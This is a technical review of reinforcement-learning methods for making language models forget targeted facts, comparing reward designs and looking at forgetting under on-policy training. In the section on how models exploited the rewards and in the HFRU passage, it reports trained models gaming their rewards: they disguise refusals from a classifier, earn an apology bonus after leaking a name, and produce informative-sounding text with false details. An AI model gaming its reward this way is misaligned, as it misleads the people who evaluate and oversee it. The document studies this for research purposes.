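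With the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on questions about the people to forget fell from 59.2% to 11.2%. It fell only to 24.0% with equal weights for all tokens and to 28.0% with random weights, so choosing the right tokens helps. But when Ding and colleagues replaced the model's own answers with a fixed set, accuracy fell only to 57.0%. In this experiment, training on fresh answers mattered far more than finding the fact within them. Every version left retained knowledge almost unaffected. An accuracy of 11.2% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the model declines to choose or avoids the correct option, neither of which a model that had never seen these people would do.

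### Training the part that sees

Another way to target a fact, in a model that handles images, is to train only the part of the network that recognises it. These models have a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language decoder, which writes the answer. HFRU, the method introduced in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), usually trains only the encoder.

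An experiment with faces shows why that may help. After NPO training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B avoided naming the people it was meant to forget in 98.7% of its answers when asked who was in the picture. But it could still match the names to the faces. When asked directly whether a picture showed, for example, the football manager Alex Ferguson, it avoided saying yes only 1.3% of the time.

HFRU first trains the model with supervision on captions that replace the target word with another, so a picture of a dog is paired with a description of a rabbit. It then applies GRPO with five answers per question. Each mention of the target or a synonym lowers the score by 0.3 in the animal experiments, and a more general word such as "animal" raises it by 0.5. A caption that mentions a dog twice scores −0.6, one that mentions a rabbit scores 0, and one that mentions an animal scores 0.5. The last two would have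 scored the same under PURGE's reward. On pictures to retain, an answer scores 1 if it contains a retained keyword.

With the bonus for general words, the model trained to forget dogs and elephants avoided both in more than 99% of answers, including answers to yes-or-no questions, and named a wrong animal in 0.25% of captions. Without the bonus, it forgot almost as well but named a wrong animal in 27% of captions. Some of those errors probably come from the first stage, which trains the model on wrong animals. Forgetting also carried over to sketches, a style the model hadn't seen in training. When Jia and colleagues trained the decoder along with the encoder, forgetting dropped sharply on yes-or-no questions, which supports their choice not to train the decoder.

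For faces, however, HFRU rewards the word "sorry" rather than a category such as "man", which would have been the natural counterpart of "animal". It therefore rewards a refusal, as RULE does. The model could exploit this reward without properly refusing. In one answer, Qwen3-VL-4B named the French politician Jean-Marc Ayrault, took it back, and then apologised for the mistake, which earned the bonus. With reinforcement learning alone, this model confidently named a wrong person in 58% of answers. Jia and colleagues reduced that to 1% by first training the whole model, including the decoder, on proper refusals.

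The loophole also violates an assumption in the paper's proof that the bonus reduces invented answers. The proof assumes that these answers never contain a rewarded word, but the Ayrault answer did. This matters because, with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A bonus for general words therefore raises the share of answers that contain them and lowers the share of all others.

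When HFRU leaves the decoder frozen, it can't change what the model learned from text. A text-only question never passes through the vision encoder, so the model answers it exactly as before. The model may no longer recognise Alex Ferguson's face, but it can still list the clubs he managed.

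## What do models learn when only the reward is changed?

RULE, PURGE and KARU differ in their models, data and starting points as well as in their rewards, so we can't tell from their published scores what the reward alone does. To isolate its effect, the table scores the same five answers to the question about Stephen King's first published novel under different rules. Two of the rules come from Balbastre and colleagues, who compared several rewards in a single training set-up. Their rubric reward uses a language model to judge whether a reply gives useful information on the broader subject without revealing anything about the target. Their refusal reward is the probability, estimated by a classifier, that the reply is a refusal.

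| Answer | RULE | PURGE | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stephen King's first published novel was *Carrie*." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| "I'm not familiar with Stephen King." | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| General remarks on horror fiction in the 1970s | 0 | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| The plot of *Carrie*, told without names | 0 | 1 | 0 | about 0 |

The last two columns give the correct scores under the rules, though a judge or classifier can get them wrong. The PURGE scores hold if the list includes King's name, as it did when Zaradoukas and colleagues tested graded rewards, and includes nothing from the plot summary.

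Under RULE's formula, the true answer and the bare "I don't know" both earn 0.5, the first for naming King and the second for refusing. A group with only these two answers gives the model nothing to learn from. Other groups can even favor the true answer. In a group with one answer of each kind, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the true answer has an advantage of +0.27 and the remarks on horror fiction have an advantage of −1.07. That update would make *Carrie* more likely. The true answer falls clearly below average only when the group contains enough refusals that name King, and RULE's warm start teaches the model to produce such refusals.

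RULE's refusal check can also reward answers that refuse and leak at once. "I'm not certain about Stephen King, but his first novel was *Carrie*" earns the full reward because it contains a refusal phrase and King's name. So does "You should check out *Carrie*, Stephen King's first novel", because Zhang and colleagues' published list of refusal patterns includes "should check". The reward doesn't discourage such answers, though they can't have been common, given how closely the list matched human judgement.

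PURGE gives a refusal that names King the same reward as the true answer, and a plot summary the same reward as "I don't know". Only the rubric reward scores the plot summary differently from the general remarks, and it gives nothing for either refusal. No answer in the table gets full marks under all four rules.

### One set-up, four rewards

To see which of these differences remain after training, Balbastre and colleagues kept everything but the reward fixed. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to forget ten people from RWKU, among them Karl Marx, Serena Williams and Bruce Lee. Each run used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and at most 150 steps. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The study covered four model sizes, four rewards and ten people, each with and without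 a warm start, for a total of 320 runs.

Balbastre and colleagues want the model to forget the target, keep its other knowledge, and answer at a more general level where it can. For example, if asked about Bruce Lee's fighting style, a model that has forgotten him should say something useful about martial arts. This approach suits long, open questions better than short factual ones. Someone who asks for the title of a novel gains little from a paragraph about the genre, and may prefer a plain refusal.

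The four rewards in the study are:

- The forbidden-word reward, which is PURGE's 0-or-1 rule with PURGE's own lists.
- The anti-refusal reward, which adds pressure against refusing. With $F$ as the forbidden-word reward and $N$ as the classifier's probability that the reply is not a refusal, it equals $0.4F+0.6FN$. "I don't know" earns about 0.4, while the remarks on horror fiction and the plot summary both earn about 1.
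- The refusal reward, which is the classifier's probability that the reply is a refusal. The classifier comes from garak, an open-source toolkit for testing the security of language models.
- The rubric reward, which gives 0 to anything the classifier labels a refusal and sends the rest to a judge, GPT-5.4-nano.

The judge answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, and a fixed rule turns its answers into a score. The first line of the rule that applies sets the reward.

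| Judgement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reveals information specific to the target | 0 |
| Centers on the target or on a disguised version of the answer | 0.1 |
| Consists of boilerplate, vague redirection or broken text | 0.2 if useful, otherwise 0 |
| Gives no useful information | 0.4 |
| Leaves the broader subject | 0.6 |
| Gives useful information on the broader subject | 1 |

Like PURGE, the study has no boundary set.

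### Four outcomes from the same start

Balbastre and colleagues set aside 60 questions per person and had a different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, label each trained model's most likely answer. Semantic leakage means the answer reveals something about the target, whatever the wording. Broad helpfulness means it gives useful information on the wider subject. The refusal or avoidance label also covers changes of topic, so an answer about martial arts in general can count as both broadly helpful and avoiding. The table gives the median over the ten people for the largest model.

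| Qwen2.5 7B | Broad helpfulness | Semantic leakage | Refusal or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Warm start only | 100% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Forbidden-word reward | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Anti-refusal reward | 97.5% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Rubric reward | 98.3% | 1.7% | 77.5% |
| Refusal reward | 9.2% | 6.7% | 95.0% |

For each person, the last four models began from the same warm start and trained on the same questions, yet they behave very differently. With the rubric reward, the model leaks on about one question in 60 and almost always says something about the wider subject, so its 77.5% for refusal or avoidance mostly reflects changes of topic. With the refusal reward, the model leaks nearly as rarely but gives little other information. With the forbidden-word reward, it still reveals something about the target in half its answers.

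The 50% leakage under the forbidden-word reward varied widely between people, from about 14% to 62% for the middle half of the ten. The model named the person in a median of 35% of its answers, so some answers evidently leaked information without using the name. The model trained with the refusal reward named the person in 41% of answers but revealed something about them in only 6.7%. Many of those replies would receive no reward under PURGE.

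The broad-helpfulness score is informative only together with a low leakage rate. Under the judge's instructions, the information should not rely on facts specific to the target, but the original model scored 96.7% while leaking in practically every answer. Only the rubric reward achieved both low leakage and high broad helpfulness at every model size, with leakage never above 3.3% and broad helpfulness never below 98.3%.

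This success is less surprising than it looks, because the audit's labels closely resemble the rubric's questions. Using different models as the two judges helps guard against the trained model succeeding only by learning one judge's quirks. But the same researchers wrote both judges' instructions, with similar ideas of what counts as a leak and what counts as useful.

The forbidden-word reward had very different effects at different sizes:

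| Forbidden-word reward, after warm start | Broad helpfulness | Semantic leakage | Refusal or avoidance | Refusal or avoidance before GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 40.0% |
| 1.5B | 1.7% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 10.0% |
| 3B | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| 7B | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 0% |

This reward doesn't require a refusal, but the two smallest models ended up refusing or avoiding almost every question. This is probably because refusals are short and rarely contain a listed word, so a model that already produces some can reliably earn the reward by refusing. The last column fits this explanation, since the smallest model refused or avoided 40% of the questions before GRPO began and the largest refused none. It fits only loosely, though, because the 1.5B and 3B models started at nearly the same rate and ended with very different rates.

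These results also make it harder to say what PURGE teaches. In the published examples, Phi-3-Mini gives confident wrong answers. Under the same reward rule, a Qwen model of one size refuses, while one of another size gives general answers that leak information. The rule determines which answers are acceptable, but the model's existing tendencies largely determine which of those it learns to give.

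Each combination of person, size, reward and starting point had only one training run. The spread between people is therefore known, but we don't know how much one person's result would change if the researchers repeated the run with different random samples. Each median covers ten people, so the large gaps in leakage are convincing, but a difference such as 50.0% against 36.7% may be due to chance.

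### Similar benchmark scores for different behavior

Balbastre and colleagues also ran the RWKU benchmark on every trained model. All four rewards substantially lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's forget score. The table shows median changes in RWKU scores, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, beside the audit results.

| Qwen2.5 3B, after warm start | Change in forget score | Change in neighbour score | Semantic leakage | Broad helpfulness |
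|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden-word reward | −31.6 | −7.3 | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Anti-refusal reward | −21.7 | −5.7 | 45.0% | 95.0% |
| Rubric reward | −21.8 | −10.0 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Refusal reward | −26.1 | −12.9 | 0% | 6.7% |

The anti-refusal and rubric rewards have almost the same forget score, at 21.7 and 21.8 points, but one model leaks on 45% of the audit questions and the other on 1.7%. The forbidden-word reward has the best forget score and the second-worst leakage. Someone who saw only the benchmark would rank the four rewards wrongly for almost any purpose and couldn't tell that one model refuses everything.

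This is partly because RWKU uses ROUGE-L recall, which doesn't distinguish a refusal from a change of subject or a wrong guess. An answer can also reveal a lot about a person without containing the few words in the reference answer.

At 7 billion parameters, the audit results and the RWKU forget score diverge even more. The refusal reward cut leakage in the audit from 97.5% after the warm start to 6.7%, but the forget score ended only 3.6 points below the original model's. The warm start alone had lowered it by 3.5 points, so the reinforcement stage seems to have had almost no effect on RWKU. The forbidden-word reward lowered the forget score by 16.4 points, although the model trained with it leaks far more often in the audit.

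Balbastre and colleagues correctly conclude that the benchmark misses changes in behavior, but the audit tests only the type of question used in training, mostly long questions that name the person. Both sets of questions come from the same RWKU collection, and RWKU also uses fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts. A model that learned to refuse only the trained type of question could pass the audit and still complete a sentence about Marlon Brando. In that case, the forget score would change little because the refusals don't carry over to other types of prompt. The published figures combine all three types, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

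RWKU shows a drop in trivia performance under the rubric reward that the audit can't detect. On general trivia questions, the 7B model scored 42.8 after the warm start, 32.8 after training with the rubric reward, and 47.8 after training with the refusal reward. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning barely differed between the rewards. Learning to avoid specific facts about one person may have led the model to avoid facts elsewhere, and there was no boundary set to correct this.

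Another of the benchmark's tests measures the model's average loss on passages about the target person, where a higher loss means worse prediction. Training raised this loss in the 0.5B model under every reward. In the 7B model, the loss fell by between 0.7 and 0.9 per token, so the trained model predicts these passages better than the original did. Its loss on unrelated passages fell by at least as much, and the warm start alone had a similar effect, so the model has probably adjusted to ordinary prose in general. Still, one would not expect the loss on passages about the person to fall in a model that had lost the knowledge.

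### How models exploited the rewards

In reward hacking, a model earns a higher reward by exploiting a gap between the scoring rule and the behavior the rule is meant to encourage. Balbastre and colleagues give an example for each of the three rewards that rely on a trained classifier or a judge.

With the anti-refusal reward, the 1.5B model trained without a warm start learned to write longer refusals that the classifier didn't recognise. When asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx, it apologised, cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", and wrote three paragraphs about preferring to avoid controversial topics. The response contained no forbidden word and the classifier didn't flag it as a refusal, so it satisfied both parts of the reward. In the audit, this model's median rate of refusal or avoidance was 100%.

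The refusal reward led to the opposite error. When asked how Marlon Brando's method acting had influenced the film industry, the 7B model replied only "This method is transformative." The classifier classed this as a refusal, although the reply neither declines to answer nor expresses ignorance.

GRPO is good at finding such errors because it magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose the classifier gives seven ordinary answers a refusal probability of 0.01 and an odd fragment 0.02. After division by the group's standard deviation, the fragment has an advantage of about +2.6, almost the same as if it had received a reward of 1 and the others 0. Balbastre and colleagues round the classifier's scores to two decimal places to keep smaller fluctuations from affecting training, but a difference of 0.01 still produces nearly the full advantage. The warm-started 7B model gave no refusals in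 its most likely answers, so early training may have had little to reinforce except fragments that looked slightly more like refusals than the other answers did.

None of the rubric reward's five questions checks whether the reply is true. When asked what martial art Bruce Lee created, the 7B model wrote two paragraphs on martial arts in general and earned the full reward. The reply named no fact about Lee, but it listed *The Last Samurai* among films featuring karate, referred to an unnamed trilogy starring Jackie Chan, and broke off mid-sentence. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is generic and contains questionable details. The rubric rewards text that sounds informative, and longer training could plausibly make this problem worse.

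The forbidden-word reward uses no classifier that the model could fool, but its gaps are easier to find. It doesn't penalize paraphrases or unlisted aliases, as Zaradoukas and colleagues concede about PURGE. The lists also came from Phi-3-Mini's answers, not Qwen's, so they may omit facts that only Qwen tends to mention.

### Why cold starts stall

A reward can only reinforce answers that the model actually produces. In a cold start, reinforcement learning begins from the original model, which answers questions about famous people correctly and rarely does anything else. With a reward of 0 or 1, a group of $G$ answers provides a signal only if it contains both outcomes. If each answer has a probability $p$ of earning the reward, the chance of that is

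$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}.$$

If no answers earn the reward, the chance is zero, however good the rule is. Larger groups help little when rewarded answers are very rare. If 1% of answers earn the reward, going from eight answers to 32 raises the chance that a group contains at least one of them from about 8% to 28%, but if only 0.1% do, a group of 32 has just a 3% chance. Balbastre and colleagues tried groups of 16 and 32 in pilot runs with the forbidden-word reward on the two larger models, and the models still failed to learn.

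Their training program stopped a run if 5% or fewer of the groups had any difference in reward after one pass through the questions. With a 0-or-1 reward and groups of eight, a run reaches that 5% threshold when about 0.6% of answers earn the reward, assuming the same rate for every question. Under the rubric reward, cold-start runs passed this check for five of the ten people with the 0.5B model, two with the 1.5B model, one with the 3B model and none with the 7B model. The larger models almost always gave the specific, correct answer, so their groups rarely contained a better answer to reinforce.

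Passing the test did not guarantee a useful result, since the only 3B run that continued still leaked in 98.3% of its answers at the end. But the two successful 1.5B runs had a median leakage of 3.3% and broad helpfulness of 97.5%, so a warm start isn't strictly necessary if the model happens to produce enough suitable answers.

The problem is not specific to the rubric. With the other three rewards, the 0.5B and 1.5B models learned from a cold start for all ten people, usually by refusing, but the full results list no cold-start runs for the 3B or 7B models. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 3 8B, which RULE barely changed without a warm start. PURGE trained Phi-3-Mini from a cold start, so how a model already tends to respond matters as well as its size.

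The formula is symmetrical, so the signal also fades near the end of training. Once 99% of answers are clean, a group of eight contains a leak only 8% of the time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas et al.) describes this through the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half the answers are clean and about 0.1 when 1% or 99% are. A single leak in a group of eight is still strongly discouraged, with an advantage of −2.65, but far fewer groups contribute to training. This may be one reason why a small amount of leakage tends to survive.

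### What the warm start adds, and whom it favors

For their warm start, Balbastre and colleagues had a language model write replies of four to six sentences that move to a related subject without naming the person or repeating anything distinctive from the question. They then trained each Qwen model on these replies until more than 10% of its sampled answers earned the full rubric reward. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one that earns the full reward.

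After the warm start, the models give suitable answers some of the time, but not usually. Median leakage after this stage alone was still 55% for the 0.5B model, 80% for the 1.5B, 89% for the 3B and 97.5% for the 7B. The 7B model's most likely answers had hardly changed, but its less likely ones now included some that GRPO could reinforce. Training then succeeded with all four rewards at every model size.

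The same procedure biases the comparison between rewards in the rubric's favor. The warm start teaches the kind of answer that the rubric rewards, and the rubric is also used to decide when to stop. Training with the refusal reward had to start from a model that had just been trained to answer without refusing. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric's results don't prove it superior from a neutral starting point. A fairer test would give each reward its own warm start, or use the same one for all of them, with equal parts refusals, general answers and wrong guesses. With a warm start like RULE's, the forbidden-word reward might well have taught the 7B model to refuse.

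At each model size, training with the four rewards started from the same model and produced clearly different behavior, so the reward makes a large difference. It is still unclear which reward is best, because the answer may depend on the starting model.

### Inserting the unwanted answer

A warm start supplies wanted answers that the model would not produce by itself. A model may also rarely produce a particular output that it should avoid, and training can't discourage that output if it doesn't appear among the rollouts. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, solve this by adding the output to the group of rollouts.

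They want an agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions, to forget a particular sequence of actions. In their example, an agent has learned from a tampered demonstration to put an alarm clock on a desk and run a microwave along the way. Running a microwave is harmless in general, so the agent shouldn't lose that ability. But the tampered sequence completes the task and therefore earns the full task reward, so ordinary GRPO doesn't discourage it.

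Their method, GiRPO (Group-injected Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of real attempts and adds the unwanted sequence as if the agent had produced it. The added sequence gets a reward slightly below the worst real attempt:

$$r^{f}=\min(r_1,\dots,r_G)-\delta.$$

Simply adding the unwanted sequence to the group would distort the other advantages. Suppose four real attempts each get a reward of 10 and the unwanted sequence gets 9.9. The five rewards average 9.98 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so each real attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and the unwanted sequence has −2. The real attempts would be reinforced only because they were grouped with a lower-scoring sequence, even if all four had failed equally badly.

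GiRPO therefore computes the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the real attempts only. In the example, their advantages return to 0. The unwanted sequence would then have an advantage of −0.1 divided by zero, so the method adds a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator and sets a floor:

$$\hat A^{f}=\max\Big(\frac{r^{f}-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\,-\lambda\Big).$$

With λ at 0.1, as in Shi and Wang's example, the advantage is −0.1. In a group of four, it would be −0.1 whatever the real attempts earned, because the lowest of four unequal rewards is always at least 0.58 standard deviations below their average. At this setting, GiRPO amounts to ordinary GRPO plus a small, constant push against the unwanted sequence. Unlike the push in NPO, it doesn't weaken as the sequence becomes less likely. The method isn't fully on-policy, since the current model didn't generate the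 sequence it is learning to avoid.

Shi and Wang tested GiRPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the main experiment, the agent had to forget one sequence of actions for each of 650 tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it away. They measured exact match, the share of attempts that repeat the unwanted sequence action for action, and had a language model rate how similar each attempt was to that sequence.

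| Cleaning tasks | Exact match | Judged similarity | Task success | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33.9% | 83.0% | 91.5% | 87.3% |
| GRPO on other tasks only | 23.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% | 90.6% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 85.6% |
| NPO combined with GRPO | 12.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| GiRPO | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

GiRPO nearly eliminates exact repetition and lowers the agent's task success by about three points. NPO eliminates exact repetition too, but the agent can then hardly complete a cleaning task. Much of that collapse occurs because NPO has no examples of other ways to do the task. When Shi and Wang gave NPO alternative sequences for the same tasks, success recovered to 87.9%, with an exact match of 12.0%.

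The similarity score qualifies GiRPO's result, since it fell only from 83.0% to 60.5%. In a second test, on simulated online shopping, it fell from 86.5% to 79.5%, while exact match fell from 19.4% to 3.9%. Some similarity is unavoidable, since any way of cleaning a plate involves finding it and taking it to a sink. But the penalty applies to one exact sequence, so an agent can avoid it by changing a single step. In the alarm-clock example, an agent that took a different route to the desk but still ran the microwave would count as having forgotten and earn the full task reward. PURGE's list has the same weakness, since a near miss like "Paper Rosie" passes.

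Injection also teaches the agent what to avoid, but not what to do instead. The agent has to learn that from the task reward, and how well this works depends on what it already knows. Of the 650 unwanted sequences, 55 had failed at their task. After training, the agent never repeated any of those sequences, and its success on those tasks rose from 0 to 40%. On the 595 tasks where the unwanted sequence had worked, the agent still repeated about nine of those sequences exactly, and its success fell from 100% to 93%. A question about King's first novel has no task reward of this kind, so adding *Carrie* to the group as a bad example would make the title less likely without determining what the model says instead.

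## Does training on the model's own answers protect the target knowledge too?

Training a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had. This is called catastrophic forgetting and, unlike unlearning, it is accidental. Several studies since 2025 have found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes much less of it than supervised training. That would help unlearning, which should leave everything outside the target intact, and it might explain why PURGE did little damage to neighbouring subjects even though it used no boundary set. But the model already knows the target too, so a method that preserves existing knowledge may also preserve what the model knows about *Carrie*.

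### Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using supervised training for some and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty for others, and compared the best of each kind at the same level of skill on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised training, most steeply in mathematics.

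*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind FASD, found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
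|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

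Both groups concluded that training on fresh samples reduces forgetting. GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with or without its KL penalty, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. An on-policy method that trained only on correct answers also preserved old abilities. Supervised training on the initial model's correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting, but Chen and colleagues largely avoided this by having the current model write new answers before each pass. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a model learned several tasks in turn by reinforcement learning, but severe forgetting with supervised training.

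A likely reason is that supervised training raises the probability of every example, however unlikely the model found it, while on-policy training can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small image classifier. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many labelings solved it. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. When supervised training used the correct labels that changed the network least, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. On this account, on-policy training protects old knowledge only because it tends to find solutions close to the original model.

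The KL divergence is a weaker guide to forgetting in language models. In *RL's Razor*, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and in *Retaining by Doing*, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found negative correlations in some tests, though each had only six data points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that Qwen 2.5 3B's chemistry answers depended on. After two passes of training, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept 72.5% of these heads and the supervised model kept 59.0%, although the reinforcement learning model had the larger KL divergence from the original. That study covers only one model, but it suggests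 that a small change in a model's outputs may not mean a small change inside it.

### How few weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed lay in almost every part of the network. These results don't show that reinforcement learning edits only a small circuit for behaviour and never touches the stored facts.

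Rounding explains much of the result, however. Most models store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in this format, and most steps in reinforcement learning are smaller than that. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the model performed identically but no longer had unchanged weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a count that allows for rounding and still found far more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, though fewer than the earlier study. High counts also appear with methods that train on fixed answers, such as direct preference optimisation. The counts are therefore good evidence that the steps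 are small, but they can't show whether those steps change the weights that hold a particular fact.

### Objections from 2026

The most direct objection is that forgetting under supervised training depends on the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the case with the largest loss in the table, Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised training matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting.

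They also compared supervised training with an on-policy form of self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees a worked example. After tuning both methods for the new skill and for retention, they found little difference on chemistry questions, where supervised training gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, and self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Self-distillation was clearly better on bar exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. It also worked well across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore has an advantage on some tasks, but a smaller one than the first comparisons suggested. This objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best results from many settings.

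Reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent image-and-text tasks in sequence. With GRPO, average accuracy was 59.3% just after learning each task and fell to 48.5% by the end of the sequence. With supervised training, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. A KL penalty didn't reliably help, which they attribute to the penalty being measured on the current task while the damage occurs on earlier ones. PURGE's penalty has the same weakness because it covers only questions about the target. Luo, Wang and colleagues' bound on forgetting also multiplies the average KL divergence per token by the length of the answer, the step missing from PURGE's bound on lost ability.

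Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that models can lose skills even within a single task. As the model changes, different prompts provide a learning signal, and skills that no longer receive one can drift. To isolate this effect, they used successful answers from a GRPO run for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems, the average drop from each problem's best success rate was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. Mixing in earlier successful answers reduced forgetting.

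This could affect the boundary set in RULE. Once all eight rollouts for a question about Rowling earn the full reward, the reward no longer helps preserve that answer. If training on King questions later damages the answer, the reward has an effect again only when at least one rollout gives a bad answer.

### The policy that the objective favours

To see what happens to the target, consider one prompt and a reward that depends only on the answer. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training seeks the policy that maximises

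$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Now define another distribution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

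The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, a standard result that Chen and colleagues also use. To get π*, we multiply each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that when asked for King's first novel, the model answers *Carrie* 80% of the time, *The Shining* 10% of the time, and gives a harmless answer, such as a refusal or remarks on horror fiction, the other 10%. A harmless answer gets a reward of 1, and the two titles, which are on the forbidden list, get 0. With β at 0.5, the probability of a harmless answer is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.39, so $Z$ is 0.739 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.639.

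| Answer | Reward | Before | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 10% | 45.1% | 99.96% |
| *Carrie* | 0 | 80% | 48.8% | 0.036% |
| *The Shining* | 0 | 10% | 6.1% | 0.0045% |

*Carrie* is eight times as likely as *The Shining* in every column. A weaker penalty makes leaks very rare, yet whenever the model does name one of the two titles, it picks the true one 89% of the time, exactly as before. In general, for any two answers $a$ and $b$,

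$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

The objective can't change the relative probability of two answers that earn the same reward. It therefore shifts probability from leaking answers to harmless ones but keeps the model's preference for the truth among the leaking answers. A model that had never read about King would not have this preference.

This result depends on the two titles earning equal rewards. PURGE gives Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* a reward of 1 because it isn't on King's list. If that false title replaced *The Shining* in the example, *Carrie* would end up only 1.08 times as likely as Hemingway's novel with β at 0.5, and far less likely with β at 0.1. PURGE's published answer to the question names Hemingway's novel, which fits this calculation. Under RULE, *Carrie* and *The Shining* each earn 0.5 if the reply names King, so the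 ratio of their probabilities stays at its value in the warm-started model, which is RULE's reference.

### Where the derivation stops

Real training may end far from the best policy. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Balbastre and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, before rescaling, so leaks that the reward can detect should almost vanish. But after a short run, their largest model trained with the forbidden-word reward still often named the person.

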